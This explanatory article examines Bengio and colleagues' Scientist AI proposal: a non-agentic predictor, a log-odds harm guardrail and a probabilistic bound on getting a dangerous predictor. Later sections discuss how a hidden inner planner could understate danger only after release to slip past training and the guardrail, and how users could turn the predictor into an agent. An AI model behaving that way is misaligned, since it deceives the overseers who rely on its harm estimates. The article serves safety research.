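where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that someone actually publishes the forecast. Both 5% and 95% pass this test. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then chooses between them by rules that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that does less harm. Any preference about the outcome is therefore in the scaffold, where people can see it.

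The paper also defines having no stake mathematically. Swapping future events that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails in future coin tosses, must make no difference. In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and is more likely to move up if the predictor forecasts that it will. Under the definition, if the forecasts push the counter up when it is at −3, they must push it down equally hard when it is at +3. The predictor therefore can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides. It can still steer the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image, so the definition doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

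Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior has this property and require the training process to have it too. They admit that the property would be difficult to verify from the system's behaviour. A company might also find the rule hard to follow. If it replaced a predictor with a more cheerful version because customers complained of gloomy answers, the company would be selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers.

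### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To limit the damage, a guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. The system withholds any answer that would raise the logarithm of the odds too much. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, which raises their logarithm by about 0.7.

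Because the predictor itself supplies these estimates, a bad predictor could let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers at all. They then prove that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If we sort a vast number of untrained networks with random weights into narrow bands, so that all the networks in a band are about equally far from the ideal posterior, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. If no more than one network in a million is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply this fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one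 in a thousand.

The proof takes only a few lines. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times what it was before, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. This remains true of the average, however training distributes the networks among the bands. The formula is reassuring only if both quantities are small, and nobody can calculate either of them directly. The rest of the case combines proofs, assumptions and informal arguments:

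| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if training can't raise the dangerous fraction in any band by more than C_bad | Proof |
| The ideal posterior has no stake in the effects of its answers | Proof |
| With enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident when the ideal posterior isn't | Proof, assuming that the predictor approaches the ideal posterior |
| The hidden variables will have their intended meanings | Informal argument |
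| R_shell and C_bad are small | Informal argument |
| The guardrail would be safe enough if it used the ideal posterior | Assumption |

The assumption about the guardrail matters because small risks can add up. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 might all pass the guardrail, yet together they could multiply the odds by nearly 150.

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes 100 healthy users seriously ill. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 of the chatbot's replies to each user, which is 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one network in a hundred makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of networks making all of them is

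0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

An appendix gives a similar geometric argument. It treats a network's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each possible question. Suppose there are a billion questions, and the harm depends on errors in 10,000 of them. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 10,000 questions account on average for a hundred-thousandth of its squared length, and arrows that point mostly towards the harmful errors are extremely rare.

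But a network's errors are often far from independent. Wang and colleagues found a single feature in GPT-4o that made its answers malicious on many subjects. In the chatbot example, if the guardrail mistakenly treated users who stop complaining as recovered, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. If one network in a thousand made it, R_shell would be at least about one in a thousand. According to the paper, the calculation is illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. According to its appendix, the estimate could also collapse if harmful errors lie in directions in which networks commonly vary.

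Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so a good predictor ends up in a band that they hardly ever reach. For the bound to be useful there, R_shell has to be small among the rare random networks that do predict that well. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about these networks. Perhaps most of them are harmless, or perhaps a network that predicts people very well usually contains something that can plan. Researchers can't find out by generating random networks, because getting a good one would take practically forever. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics could help. They also point out that finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

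They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal about the effects of answers, and so could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. That is a good reason to expect fewer problems than with reinforcement learning, where deception can be rewarded. But ordinary language-model pretraining doesn't reward a model for the effects of its answers either, and it still teaches the model to play villains, because the text contains them. If Scientist AI avoids this, it will have to be because of the communication acts.

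The bound also excludes harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The paper measures danger by the ideal posterior, so a hazard that nothing in the data suggests wouldn't count either. The critic who posed the dilemma pointed out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, an honest system might describe steps that included building an AI agent to do it. That answer could be dangerous without being a lie, though the guardrail should withhold it if it detects the danger.

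### Who converts the text?

Bengio and colleagues list what the converter must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. Part of the job is easy, since a short program could record that a website contained certain words on a given date without understanding them.

Turning those words into separate claims is much harder. "He said it would be ready by Friday" is a useful record only if the converter can identify who "he" is, what would be ready, and which Friday he meant. Fiction is harder still. When Iago suggests to Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, the converter must record that Shakespeare wrote a play in which a character does this, not that a soldier called Iago once accused a general's wife of infidelity.

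The obvious tool for converting people's words into records is a language model pretrained on human text. The predictor would still start from random weights, as the plan requires, but its training data would have passed through a model that can play malicious characters. This seems less dangerous than using such a model as an agent, because the converter mostly labels other people's words and researchers can compare a sample of its records with the originals. Cloud and colleagues found that a model's preferences can pass to another model through innocent-looking data, but later work by Nief and colleagues suggests that this happens only under narrow conditions.

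Wrong labels are probably a bigger risk than hidden preferences. Under Bayes' rule, a statement recorded as fact has a probability of one, and no later evidence can lower it. If the converter recorded a confident liar's claim as a fact, the predictor would have to explain all other evidence in a way that kept the claim true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and would handle them by checking the data and making the predictor less certain. They leave attacks on the converter to future work.

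### Is the villain still in there?

To explain a fraudster's emails, the predictor needs a good model of how fraudsters think and write. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough predictor could also do what a language model does. Someone could give it the beginning of an email and ask how likely each possible next word is. A simple program could pick a word according to those probabilities, add it to the email and repeat the process. The result would read like an ordinary language model's output, so Scientist AI could also be used to write the fraudster's next email.

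Scientist AI could therefore still play a malicious character, and the critic's sentence is literally true of it. But its default should differ from a language model's. A language model has to continue a text as some speaker, whereas Scientist AI would answer a question about the factory with a probability, without needing to choose a resident to imitate.

Experiments on ordinary language models give this idea some indirect support, though none of the models were trained with Bengio's objective. Models learned something different from insecure code when the context explained the code, and a communication act is meant to provide that kind of context. The model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German when researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, as one would expect if describing a character teaches the ability without changing the model's default behavior.

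Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and reporting what happened. They proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but added that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

### A planner inside the predictor

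A network might also develop an inner optimiser, a part that pursues its own goal regardless of what people ask. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would never reward such a goal, and that the predictor has no memory of earlier questions, which makes long schemes harder. To cause serious harm, the inner optimiser would have to understate the danger repeatedly, and training penalises such errors.

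They also rely on the Explainer, which proposes a chain of statements for difficult questions. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement. If a hidden planner influenced the answer, either people could read its plans in the statements, or the probabilities would be inconsistent, which training also penalises.

These replies make a hidden planner less likely but don't rule one out. Having no memory may not prevent coordination, since the same network could arrive at the same plan each time. Training also penalises only the errors made during training. A planner that answered every training question well, and understated the danger only in situations that first arose after release, would receive almost no penalty. The design reserves a minimum share of training for safety questions, which should help. But Bengio and colleagues accept that any predictor with limited training may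 be overconfident on some rare questions, and that a network could have beliefs it can't put into words.

The ideal posterior might also give weight to a theory that contains a scheming agent, as in Christiano's argument about distant civilisations. The paper argues that this should make the system more cautious. If the evidence pointed to a malicious agent, an honest predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This argument works for an ordinary schemer, such as an employee covering up a theft, but it is less convincing for Christiano's civilisations, which would control the predictions themselves, including those of harm.

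### Building one

The 2026 paper requires a training objective that reaches its lowest value only at the ideal posterior, but leaves the choice of objective open. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested generative flow networks, which learn to produce explanations in proportion to their probability. Researchers had already used these networks to approximate the posterior over simple causal models. But those theories were short and covered narrow subjects, and no one had yet shown that the method would work on a much larger scale. The 2025 paper also warns that training could miss good theories, much as someone with only an altimeter could miss a mountain they had never visited. To reduce this risk, the system would consider all the theories that human scientists have already proposed, which is another use for human text.

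Bengio and colleagues list tests of the conversion and of the predictor's caution as future work. It would be useful to train two small models on the same documents, one in the ordinary way and the other on communication acts with hidden variables. Researchers could then train both a little further on bad medical advice and check whether the second was less likely to become broadly malicious. A university might be able to afford this with models the size of those Tice and colleagues used.

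A working guardrail would need to be much larger. Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Some critics fear that leading models are improving too fast for Scientist AI to be ready in time. The 2026 paper argues that a predictor could in principle match a language model given the same data and computing power, but it describes this as an engineering requirement and doesn't test it.
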